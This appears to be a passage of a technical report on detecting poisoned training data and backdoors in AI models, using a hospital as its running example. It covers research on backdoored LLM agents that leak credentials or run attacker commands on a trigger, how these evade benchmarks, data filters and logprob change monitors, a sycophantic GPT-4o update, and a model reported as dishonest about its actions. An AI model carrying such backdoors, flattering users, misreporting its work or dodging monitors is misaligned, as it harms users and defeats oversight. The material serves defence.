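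The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. Setting limits on bad data as a percentage is therefore risky, because a limit of 0.01% allows 100 bad records in a dataset of a million but 10,000 in a dataset of 100 million.

The number of poisoned examples required depends on the behaviour. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an agent to secretly send out a user's credentials once the date in its instructions reached a chosen year. In 161 training runs, the backdoor never appeared with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and it became common at about 1,000. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

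Ordinary benchmarks did little to reveal the corruption in either study. Souly and colleagues compared a clean 6.9-billion-parameter model with one that had a backdoor for switching from English to German, and the two models' scores differed by at most one point on each of eight benchmarks. Pallakonda and colleagues also tried four tests of safety and factual accuracy, and the poisoned models did better than the clean model on one of them.

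Later training may remove a backdoor, but an operator cannot count on it. The pretraining backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested did not survive further training into an assistant, but those that Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues planted in command-line agents did (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*). They corrupted 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training set, and the resulting backdoor made an agent run a command that downloads and executes an attacker's program.

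They tested two triggers. One was a file path containing a company's name, which is ordinary text that a user's own request might include. The other was a string of rare characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The table shows the results for the largest model, with 4 billion parameters.

| Measure | Ordinary trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with the malicious command in at least one of 32 answers | 92.7% | 10.5% |
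| Share of all answers with the malicious command | 50.9% | 1.8% |

The much-quoted success rate of about 92% therefore counts a prompt as a success even if 31 of its 32 answers are harmless. This measures the danger reasonably well, since an attacker may need only one harmful answer, but a tester who asks each question once should use the second row.

Testers are also likely to learn more from varying their prompts than from repeating the same one many times. If every prompt with the rare trigger had a 1.8% chance of producing the command, about 44% of prompts would produce it at least once in 32 tries. Only 10.5% did, so some prompts set off the backdoor much more readily than others.

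Without a trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in 0.0% of answers to a standard set of 300 requests, and in at most 0.06% of answers to the main test prompts with the trigger removed. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the clean one scored 58.3%. At a dose of 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the rare trigger still worked on 1.4% of prompts, but only one model was trained at that dose.

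### Why random probes fail against a secret trigger

The formula for probe coverage works when corruption affects a topic that the hospital might ask about. For a backdoor, f is the share of probes that contain the trigger. If the trigger is ten random letters, there are 26¹⁰, or about 141 trillion, possibilities, and a tester who tried a million a second would need about four and a half years to try them all. Close guesses may not help, because the models that Souly and colleagues trained usually behaved normally when given a similar phrase.

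If none of the hospital's questions contains the trigger, f is zero, and adding more questions of the same kind does not improve the chance of detecting the corruption.

Testers have a better chance of finding an ordinary trigger, because they can vary the conditions that a real request might contain. They could run the same probes with many different dates for the agent that changed its behaviour in a certain year. They could also vary the user's location, account type, file names and available tools. But ten options for each of these five conditions give 100,000 combinations, and the trigger may be something nobody thought to vary.

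Some backdoors leak: the unwanted behaviour occasionally appears without the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues increased this leakage by raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The poisoned agents made the malicious call on 0% to 0.6% of ordinary requests at a temperature of 0, and on 2.1% to 4.1% at a temperature of 2. A clean model never made the call in 12,000 trials. With a 2% leak, about 150 requests would give a 95% chance of seeing the call at least once.

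The researchers recognised the call because they already knew what it looked like, and they have not tried the method on other malicious behaviour. A high temperature could reveal an agent that sends passwords to an unknown address. But it also makes clean models give strange answers, so a tester would have trouble telling whether an occasional wrong drug dose came from a backdoor.

An investigator who adapts questions to earlier answers can do better than one who uses a fixed list. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), an AI investigator questioned 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The researchers had trained the models not to admit to these behaviours, which included flattery and secret political loyalties. The investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with its best tool, which used a second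 model to write varied texts for the target to continue.

These rates are not directly comparable with the statistical power of an alarm, because the investigator knew that each model had a hidden behaviour and could make ten guesses. It would presumably have made ten guesses about a clean model too, so the results give no false alarm rate.

### Checking the data and the weights

A backdoor that a benchmark misses can also get past a filter on the training data. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a filter that removes text with high perplexity. At a false alarm rate below 5%, it caught 2.8% of poisoned examples for one task and none for two others. The poisoned examples typically had lower perplexity than the clean ones, so the filter was unlikely to remove them.

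A filter for high training loss did even worse, with AUCs of 0.029, 0.000 and 0.000. An AUC of zero means that every poisoned example had a lower loss than every clean one, so flagging the lowest losses instead would have separated these examples almost perfectly. The researchers mention that reversing the filters might help, but separating the examples would be harder in practice. They compared equal numbers of clean and poisoned examples, whereas a real dataset may contain thousands of clean records with low loss for every poisoned one. Engineers should at least inspect samples with the highest and lowest scores.

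The weights may also contain evidence of poisoning. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.3 70B with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. The largest values in these matrices tended to be higher when 50% of the training examples were poisoned than when none were, and higher still at 100%. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether one model's weights are unusually large without a clean model for comparison.

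Pallakonda and colleagues compared poisoned models with clean models trained using the same recipe. They used the KS statistic to measure how far each model's weights had moved from the original. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the largest value was 0.0067 after poisoned training and 0.0030 after clean training. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the values were 0.041 and 0.028.

Both studies used a lot of poisoned data, and neither shows that checking weights would detect a few bad records in a large archive. An operator whose archive is already corrupt may also be unable to train a clean model for comparison. No single threshold would work for every model, because the clean 8-billion-parameter model's weights moved much further than those of the poisoned 4-billion-parameter model.

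### Measuring a system's own blind spot

Published detection rates come from other models and data. A hospital can measure how much its own checks catch by planting harmless corruption in a test copy of its system. *Excess Separability* (2026), which concerns benchmark questions leaked into training data, calls the smallest detectable number of insertions the detection floor. It cites tests in which every method did little better than guessing when questions had been inserted only once or twice.

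The hospital could run the trial as follows:

1. Copy the data pipeline, the monitors and the model to an isolated system. Nobody should use the corrupted models for patients, and engineers should keep a separate list of the planted records so that they can delete them afterwards.
2. Choose an error that would do little harm if it escaped. In a language model, this could be the year in which a well-known hospital opened. In an X-ray model, it could be a label for whether the patient is wearing a necklace.
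3. Let one team plant the errors and another run the usual checks at their usual thresholds. The second team should not know the topic, the dose or the starting date. Include some copies without planted errors to measure false alarms.
4. Raise the dose in steps, for example from 100 to 300, 1,000 and 3,000 records, and spread each dose over as many batches as a patient attacker might use. Train several models at each dose.
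5. Ask direct questions about the planted error to confirm that the model learned it. Otherwise, the team might count a harmless dose as a missed attack.
6. Record which check fired first, how many batches had passed since the first planted record, and how often the model was giving the wrong answer by then.

The fourth step calls for several models because training can be unpredictable near the minimum dose. In one setting, Pallakonda and colleagues trained four models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices during training. Depending on the model, the backdoor worked on 23% to 99.7% of triggered requests, although the models' final losses were almost identical.

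The fifth step is easy to overlook. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that only seven of 13 AuditBench models passed a check for their planted behaviour. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour on more than half of the relevant prompts, and the researchers had to be confident that this rate was at least 20 percentage points above the original model's.

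Suppose the hospital trains five models at each dose over eight quarters and gets these results:

| Records planted | Models that learned the error | Of those, models caught | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 5 | No false alarms | – |
| 100 | 0 of 5 | – | – |
| 300 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 3 | Not caught |
| 1,000 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 7 quarters |
| 3,000 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 quarters |

The models start to learn the error somewhere between 100 and 300 corrupted records, but the checks still miss most of this corruption at 1,000. At 3,000 records, the checks caught it in five tests out of five. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the true detection rate could still be as low as 55%. To be 95% confident that the rate is at least 80%, the hospital would need 14 successes out of 14.

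Training that many models is expensive, but some of the work needs no training. Engineers can test batch screens and data drift monitors on the planted records alone. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) distinguishes between the amount of contamination in training and the share of test questions it affects. Engineers can vary that share by changing the mix of questions, without training a new model as they would have to do to vary the amount. The hospital could therefore use one corrupted model to find out how many probes on the planted topic its benchmark needs.

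Running the trials on smaller models would also reduce the cost, but the results might be misleading. With the ordinary trigger, the backdoor that Xinyan Hu and colleagues planted worked on 13.1% of prompts in a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 92.7% in one with 4 billion. A hospital that ran its trial on the smaller model could conclude that a dose is harmless when it would corrupt the model the hospital uses.

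The form of the planted error matters too. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, the investigator's best tool identified up to 86.6% of the behaviours that models had learned from written descriptions, but it was much less useful for those learned from example conversations. A trial that uses only crude errors will also overstate how well the checks work. In the simulated robot experiments by Hu, Sun and Zheng, a screen did little better than guessing when the poisoned data stayed close to clean data. The hospital should include some errors that closely resemble real records, and keep the corrupted models so that it can try each new check on them without retraining.

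## Watching the served model for unannounced changes

A hospital that rents its clinical language model from a vendor needs to know whether the model answering doctors today is still the one it approved. The hospital's software sends requests to the vendor's servers through an API, and the vendor can change what runs there without telling anyone. The vendor might compress the model to save money, retrain it to fix a fault, or edit the system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before a user's message.

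Insiders can make changes too. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

A change test compares the model's current outputs with those it gave when it was approved. Determining whether the new outputs are worse still requires a benchmark.

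| Event | Change test | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor moves the model to new hardware | May fire | No real loss |
| The vendor compresses the model too much | Should fire | A loss, if it is large enough to measure |
| An intruder substitutes a version with a backdoor | Should fire | Usually no loss, because no question contains the trigger |
| The vendor releases a planned update trained on corrupted data | Fires, as it would for a clean update | A loss only if the questions cover what the corruption affects |

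The last row describes a severe limitation for detecting slow data corruption, which reaches a model through training and so normally arrives in a planned update. If the hospital ran a change test on its X-ray model while the 250 false labels came in over eight quarters, the test would detect a change after each of the eight updates, but it would also do so if the data were clean. Change tests are useful between updates, when the operator expects the model to stay the same.

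A hospital that runs the model on its own machines can start by comparing the hash of the weights file with the one it recorded at approval. But a matching hash does not cover the system prompt or the serving software, and the server may have loaded a different file, so testing the running model is still worthwhile.

### Comparing log probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, calculating a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picking one. A log probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of one of these probabilities. If a token's probability falls from 60% to 58%, the model will still usually write that token, so a reader wouldn't notice the change. But the change is visible in the logprob, which falls from −0.511 to −0.545, and some APIs report the logprobs of the 5 to 20 most probable tokens.

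Engineers can't simply check that the logprobs are identical, because the rounding errors that make an unchanged model's answers vary also affect its logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues therefore treat each logprob as a noisy measurement and compare averages. Their method, logprob tracking, works like this:

1. At approval, send the model the single letter "x" ten times, ask for one token of output each time, and save the logprobs.
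2. Later, send the same ten requests to the served model.
3. If a token is missing from one response's list but present in another's, give it the lowest logprob in the list that lacks it. Its true logprob cannot be higher than that.
4. Average each token's logprob over the ten requests from each period.
5. Calculate the average absolute difference between the two periods.

If a_i and b_i are token i's average logprobs in the two periods and n is the number of different tokens, the test statistic is

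S = (1/n) × sum over i of |a_i − b_i|.

Suppose the API returns three tokens:

| Token | Average at approval | Average today | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.50 | −0.53 | 0.03 |
| B | −1.60 | −1.52 | 0.08 |
| C | −2.90 | −2.86 | 0.04 |

S is 0.15/3, or 0.05. To find out whether chance could explain a value this large, the computer shuffles the 20 responses between the two periods 1,000 times, as it would for MMD. If four of the shuffles give an S of at least 0.05, the p-value is 0.004, and the hospital can conclude that something about the model or its servers has changed.

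The letter "x" works as a prompt, even though it has nothing to do with medicine, because fine-tuning or compressing a model usually alters all its weights slightly, which shifts its response to almost any prompt. For the same reason, the hospital may be able to detect a newly installed backdoor without knowing its trigger, which it cannot do with benchmark questions. Longer prompts helped very little. The AUC for a 33-token prompt was only about one percentage point higher than for "x".

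### How small a change the test detects

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how sensitive change tests are. They made 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, 290 in total. They fine-tuned some versions for 1 to 512 steps, with one example per step, and fine-tuned others with LoRA. The fine-tuning examples were ordinary conversations with GPT-4, chosen to make the changes subtle. In the remaining versions, they either set a share of the weights to zero (pruning) or added random noise to all of them.

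They compared logprob tracking with two other tests. One asked 100 algebra questions from MMLU and measured how much the accuracy on each question had changed. Unlike McNemar's test, it adds up gains and losses instead of offsetting them, so it can detect a change that leaves the total score the same. The other was Model Equality Testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin published in 2025. It collects 50-token answers to 25 prompts and compares the two sets of answers using MMD, measuring the similarity of two answers by how many positions contain the same token.

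| Method | AUC | 95% confidence interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| MMLU algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The intervals for logprob tracking and the algebra questions overlap considerably, so the evidence that logprob tracking is cheaper is much stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate overall. The costs use GPT-4.1 prices and assume that the operator sends each prompt once an hour. A test needs ten responses to each prompt, so $0.14 a year pays for one complete test every ten hours. A complete test every hour would cost only about $1.40 a year. By contrast, DailyBench, which ran a general benchmark on five models four times a day, shut down after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

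Logprob tracking was much better at detecting the smallest changes. It reached an AUC of 0.9 when the researchers had pruned only 0.1% of a model's weights. The algebra questions reached that level when about 6% of the weights were pruned, and Model Equality Testing when 50% were. Logprob tracking could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which changes the weights much less per step than ordinary fine-tuning. In the smallest model, one step of ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights a distance of 0.000013, and LoRA needed about 256 steps to move them as far. This matters because tampering with a model through LoRA takes little compute, and Yang and colleagues used it for one of their poisoned medical models. However, TinyChange used a very low learning rate, the setting that controls how far each step moves the weights.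 An attacker would have to train for long enough to change the model's behaviour, which might also make the change detectable.

TinyChange contains no backdoored models, so this remains a guess. It also has no equivalent of Microsoft's sleeper agents, which required editing fewer than ten neurons. Such an edit might not affect the response to "x".

### Monitoring live services

The researchers also sent "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (addresses that each serve one model) run by ten providers. They collected over 1.7 million responses in more than four months.

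An hourly test with a 5% false alarm rate would raise about 440 false alarms a year on each endpoint, so they used a much stricter rule. They compared each set of 24 responses with the 24 before it, and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 is a large change, meaning that a typical token's probability has risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.7.

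This rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three involved open-weight models, which customers might expect to be especially stable because anyone can download a fixed copy. The rule flagged no changes on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. It is therefore unclear how many of the 37 were real, how many real changes the rule missed, or whether any did harm. At least one was probably trivial. The text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which suggests a small change to the software that converts tokens into text.

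The live monitor was probably much less sensitive than the method was on TinyChange. It also used a sliding reference, so someone could avoid an alarm by altering a model in many small steps. A hospital with only one or two models to watch could instead use the responses it saved at approval as a fixed reference, and set the alarm threshold based on several weeks of normal fluctuation.

Many hospitals could not use logprob tracking, because only 164 of 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, returned logprobs. Providers can also make the test more expensive by requiring longer outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI set a minimum of 16 output tokens for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, but not on its own API.

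A dishonest provider could recognise the monitoring prompt and send it to the old model. Using several secret prompts that look like ordinary requests would make this harder. A provider could instead give customers a cryptographic proof of which model produced an answer, but Chauvin and colleagues report that one such system takes several minutes per proof for a 13-billion-parameter model. Other systems need less computation, but they also require the provider's cooperation.

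### Tests that need only the text

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduced B3IT, a method for services that do not return logprobs. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely.

Suppose the model's raw scores for its two leading tokens differ by a gap g. Ignoring all other tokens, it picks the higher-scoring one with probability

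p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)),

where T is the temperature. The table shows what happens if a small change to the weights increases the gap by 0.1.

| Gap | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 0.1 | From 50% to 52.5% | From 50% to 99.995% |
| From 2 to 2.1 | From 88.1% to 89.1% | 100% before and after |

At a low temperature, the tied prompt's output goes from an even split between two tokens to an almost certain result, while the other prompt's output shows no change. The squared signal-to-noise ratio for a small change in the gap is proportional to p(1 − p)/T². As T approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit if the tokens are tied and shrinks to zero if they are not. The researchers proved a more general version for any number of tokens.

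Exact ties between two tokens are fairly common in practice because models round their scores. To find them, B3IT sends many very short prompts three times each at a temperature of zero and keeps those that produce different answers. It then records 50 answers to each of five of these border inputs as the reference. Later tests collect only three answers to each. If the model has changed, one of the two tied tokens will usually disappear from the answers.

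Using several prompts is important because three answers to an evenly tied prompt will all match by chance a quarter of the time. With five such prompts, the chance that this happens for all of them is about 0.1%.

The researchers tested B3IT on nine models, using an extended version of TinyChange with even smaller changes. It reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, which pays for a complete test every hour. No other text-only method scored above 0.61 at that price, and Model Equality Testing needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. B3IT's AUC for detecting a single step of ordinary fine-tuning was 0.87. These AUCs are not directly comparable with those from the earlier trial, which tested different changes.

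On live services, the researchers found border inputs for 78% of 131 endpoints. In a separate trial, they tested 53 endpoints every day for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. Together AI confirmed one of these in its public changelog. It had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. The researchers counted a change only if it lasted at least four days, which reduces false alarms but would delay a warning by four days. B3IT did not work on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the researchers couldn't see the model's first token.

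Engineers can also look for changes in writing style. In *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025), researchers had language models write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets. They measured features such as sentiment, vocabulary variety and how formal or confident the writing sounded. KS tests comparing the distribution of each feature could tell the models apart.

This approach gives some idea of what has changed, such as the model's tone. But it takes far more text. The researchers generated 2,000 reviews from each OpenAI model to tell one model from another, which is much easier than detecting a small edit. They also combined the p-values of several features with Fisher's method, which assumes the tests are independent. Features of the same text are often related, so an operator who combined them this way could get more false alarms than intended.

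### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

A planned update can pass its tests and still make a model worse. OpenAI released such an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and supported impulsive decisions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results.

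By Sunday 27 April, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI edited the system prompt that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update had been in use for several days in a product with 500 million weekly users. That figure is from *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

OpenAI thinks several changes that had each looked beneficial alone combined to cause the sycophancy. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Nobody had attacked the model, but an attacker who could submit enough ratings might exploit the same weakness.

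A change test would have detected the update immediately. This could have helped an outside operator, since OpenAI expected the effect to be subtle and did not announce the update proactively. But the operator would then have needed its own test questions about flattery to find out what was wrong.

OpenAI afterwards added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if other measures looked good. It appears to have followed a similar policy in September 2026, when it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Citing the *Wall Street Journal*, Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

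### Faults outside the weights

Users can get worse answers even if nobody has altered the model's weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three faults in the systems that serve its Claude models.

The longest began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August sent many more requests there, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some had many messages misrouted, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first.

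The other two faults began in late August. A misconfiguration occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and obvious errors into code. A compiler bug sometimes made the software discard the most probable next token.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Its evaluations did not show the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, a month after the fault began, although some platforms received the fix later. It has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users.

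A change test that sends one request an hour might also have missed the routing fault. When 0.8% of requests were going to the wrong servers, there would be an 82% chance that none of the test's 24 daily requests was affected. Even at 16%, only about four would be. Averaging the 24 responses would hide most of the difference, so an operator should also look for individual responses that are far from normal. The compiler bug could be even harder to find with logprobs, because it affected how the software chose a token from the probabilities and might not have changed the reported probabilities.

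In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described a similar episode, this time caused by changes to the product.

| Change to Claude Code | In place | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to reduce delays | 4 March to 7 April | Users found it less intelligent |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an hour's inactivity, which a bug then repeated on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | It became forgetful and repetitive |
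| An instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

At first, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems. Anthropic had tested the instruction to keep answers short for several weeks without finding a loss. Engineers found the 3% drop only when they ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt one at a time. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to that prompt, introduce risky changes gradually and have more of its staff use the same version as customers.

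Anthropic's API was unaffected throughout, so a change test that sent "x" to the API would have found nothing. A hospital should therefore send at least some test questions through the same software that its doctors use. Some tests should be long conversations with pauses of over an hour, since the deletion bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle that long.

Complaints like these can be hard to trace to a single cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that OpenAI investigated complaints about its coding agent Codex and found no large fault that would explain a steady decline. The investigators instead blamed a combination of smaller faults and gradual shifts in behaviour, some of them encouraged by new features.

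OpenAI's investigation missed another fault. A similarly titled page by an outside developer, *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, traces it to a version of the Codex command-line program released on 1 October 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings. The developer reported the cause on 8 January 2026, more than three months after that release, with benchmarks and instructions for reproducing the fault.

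## After an alarm: finding the cause and returning to a clean model

An alarm shows that something has changed, but the cause could be chance, a faulty test, a new scanner or an attacker. If the hospital network keeps retraining its X-ray model while engineers investigate, it may feed the model more bad data. If it stops retraining at every alarm, the model will soon be out of date. The engineers can set aside the affected batch immediately, which costs little, and then work in this order:

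1. Repeat the check on fresh samples.
2. Rule out faults in the measurement.
3. Find which inputs and data sources changed.
4. Compare saved versions of the model.
5. Decide whether to pause retraining, and for which sources.

### Checking that the alarm is real

Suppose a weekly check has a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, and there is a real problem in 1% of weeks. Only about 14% of its alarms will be real. If engineers repeat the check on independent data and it fires again, the probability of a real problem rises to about 72%. The new data should come from the same part of the population that triggered the alarm. If the model got worse on pneumonia in one demographic group, a random sample of new X-rays would contain too few of that group's pneumonia cases to confirm the decline.

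Engineers should then run the archived original model on the same test. If its score has fallen too, the fault is probably in the questions, the grader or the machines.

Hardware can also damage the model itself. In silent data corruption, a processor produces a wrong number without reporting an error. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) explains that when many processors train a model together, they combine their results, so one wrong number spreads to all of them and can't be traced to its source. SCOUT has processors with equivalent copies of the model repeat the same calculation on the same input, then looks for one whose result differs from the majority. A hospital that trains on a single machine could repeat part of the training run on another and compare the results, allowing for rounding errors.

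### Tracing the change to a source

Dividing the data by source can reveal corruption that is hard to see in the total. Suppose the 250 false labels all came from one of 50 equally large hospitals. Across the network, they lower the number of pneumonia labels over eight quarters by only 0.83 standard deviations. That one hospital supplied 20,000 of the million images, so it should have about 2,000 pneumonia labels, with a standard deviation of 42. A shortfall of 250 is 5.9 standard deviations. Hospitals treat different patients, so engineers should compare each one with its own history.

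When engineers know only that the model gives a certain wrong answer, they can look for training records that push the model towards it. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) does this with gradients, which describe how training on one example would change the model's weights. It scores each training example by the average similarity between its gradient and the gradients of known harmful answers.

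They tested the method on two language models that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure computer code. It had to pick out the 6,000 insecure examples from 6,000 similar but secure ones, and its AUC was 0.865 for one model and 0.604 for the other. It can process 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight high-end processors. However, bad records are much rarer in the hospital's data than in this test. If the scores followed a normal distribution, then even with an AUC of 0.865, the hospital would have to flag about 7,400 good records in a quarterly batch to find half of the 31 bad ones.

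Another approach, poison forensics, traces one wrong answer back to the training records that caused it. *UTrace* (2024) describes a version that groups suspect records by their gradients and makes the model unlearn one group at a time. If the wrong answer stays the same, the investigators rule out that group.

Many of these methods need records that operators must save during training. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) has the server store intermediate models and each contributor's updates, so that it can later trace a wrong answer to the contributors responsible. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) points out that developers of code-completion models don't keep gradients. Keeping such records also puts contributors' privacy at risk because, as *PDLRecover* (2025) notes, a curious server could inspect every contributor's past updates.

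*DebugLM* (2026) requires less storage. It trains a language model to tag its answer with the name of the dataset the answer came from whenever a prompt contains a special debugging marker. The tag could point investigators to a dataset, but they would still have to find the bad records in it.

### Natural drift and attacks

*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of adversarial drift. In an instance-based attack, an attacker adds individual corrupted records, such as the hospital's 250 false labels. These records are too scattered to cause a drift alarm, but they can stop a model from adapting properly to a real change. In a concept-based attack, the false records form a coherent group, as images from a new scanner would. They can set off an alarm, but a search for outliers won't find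 them because they resemble one another.

Most drift detectors cannot tell an attacker's changes to the data from real ones. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) explains that they treat all changes alike, even though an attacker's changes depend on the model under attack. Investigators therefore need other evidence to tell the two apart.

| Evidence | Natural drift | Attack | When they look alike |
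|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Often follows a known event and persists | May come and go | The attacker starts when a new scanner arrives |
| Sources | Every source that shares the cause | Often one contributor | Several contributors cooperate |
| Labels | Agree with independent evidence | Often wrong | The attacker adds a trigger but keeps the labels correct |
| Effect on the model | Errors on unfamiliar cases | Errors that serve a purpose | The errors resemble a known disparity |

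A faulty labelling tool would look like an attack in several of these rows. Engineers can wait to determine which of the two caused the false labels, since they need to remove them in either case.

In *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024) tried to separate drifted samples from those carrying a backdoor trigger. They trained classifiers to recognise malicious network traffic and put a trigger in 5% of the harmless training samples. To imitate drift, they left one program's traffic out of the training data.

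They then replaced some of each sample's most important features with values from malicious traffic. They did this 100 times at each noise level and averaged the classifier's raw score for "malicious". If m₀ is the original score and m is the average after the replacement, the change is

100 × |m − m₀| / |m₀|.

Damaging a trigger should undo its effect and change the score a lot. With 100 features replaced, the score changed by about 225% for samples with the trigger, 150% for unfamiliar Gmail traffic and 25% to 75% for familiar traffic. When the researchers left out a botnet called Tinba instead of Gmail, the samples with the trigger still stood out, but Tinba's traffic looked like familiar traffic.

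The best threshold was between 140% and 160%, close to the Gmail average, so an operator might flag a lot of harmless new traffic. On Android apps, the scores of samples with the trigger again changed most, followed by those of drifted samples, but the researchers give no detection rates.

Existing tools did worse. DUBIOUS, a detector designed to find triggers, caught 96% of the poisoned traffic but had an error rate of 32%, mostly because it flagged harmless traffic. That rate rose to 72% in the test with unfamiliar Gmail traffic. The drift detector CADE could not reliably distinguish poisoned apps from drifted ones.

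A hospital could adapt this test by covering small parts of an X-ray. If covering one corner changes the reading from "healthy" to "pneumonia", somebody should look at that corner. The test would not help with the 250 false labels, because they involve no trigger.

### When drift alarms and poisoned records don't match

Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, poisoned the training data of five classifiers that monitor traffic from internet-connected devices. They checked whether alarms from EDDM, which tracks the gaps between a model's errors, coincided with the altered records. No alarms coincided with altered records when the researchers had flipped labels. When they had added noise to 40% of the records, one of the 24 alarms for one classifier did. EDDM also raised up to 13 alarms for ordinary classifiers without any poisoning.

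The lack of matches is weaker evidence against EDDM than it seems. In the most extreme test, the researchers flipped the label of every training record, so any alarm on those records would have matched. The alarms probably came from other data. EDDM also fires only after several errors, so even a useful alarm would come after some of the records that caused it.

The alarms without poisoning may have occurred because some classifiers always gave the most common answer. Several of the unpoisoned classifiers had an accuracy of 94.2% and a precision of 88.8%, which are almost exactly the scores such a classifier would get if that answer were right 94.2% of the time. It would be wrong whenever the rarer class appeared, so several examples of that class close together could trigger an alarm. Nwokoye and colleagues warn against treating drift as conclusive proof of poisoning.

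### Alarms that help the attacker

An attacker may want to trigger the alarm. Korycki and Krawczyk describe a common design in which the system starts storing recent records when a detector issues a warning. If the detector then confirms the drift, the system replaces its model with one trained on those records.

Suppose the hospital used this design and stored 1,000 records. An attacker who submitted 250 false records that looked like a new kind of patient would control 25% of the new model's training data. The same 250 records would make up 0.025% of the million-image archive. The attacker could also submit false records during a real change, so that the model received contradictory examples and adapted slowly or not at all.

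Even if the experts recognise every false record, they lose time they could have used on real ones. This matters most where experts can label only a few records.

Korycki and Krawczyk built a detector to resist such attacks. It uses a small neural network to reconstruct incoming records, checks for changes in the trend of the reconstruction errors, and limits how much suspicious records can alter the network. They compared it with five existing detectors on 12 data streams of between 1 million and 9.6 million records.

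When the researchers gave 5% or 10% of the records random false labels, all the detectors still worked acceptably. At higher rates the existing detectors began to fail, and in many cases the classifiers that relied on them were close to guessing. The new detector showed no sharp decline, even at 25%. But random false labels are closer to ordinary noise than to a planned attack, since they were not designed to fool the new detector. The 25% rate is also a thousand times the rate in the hospital example.

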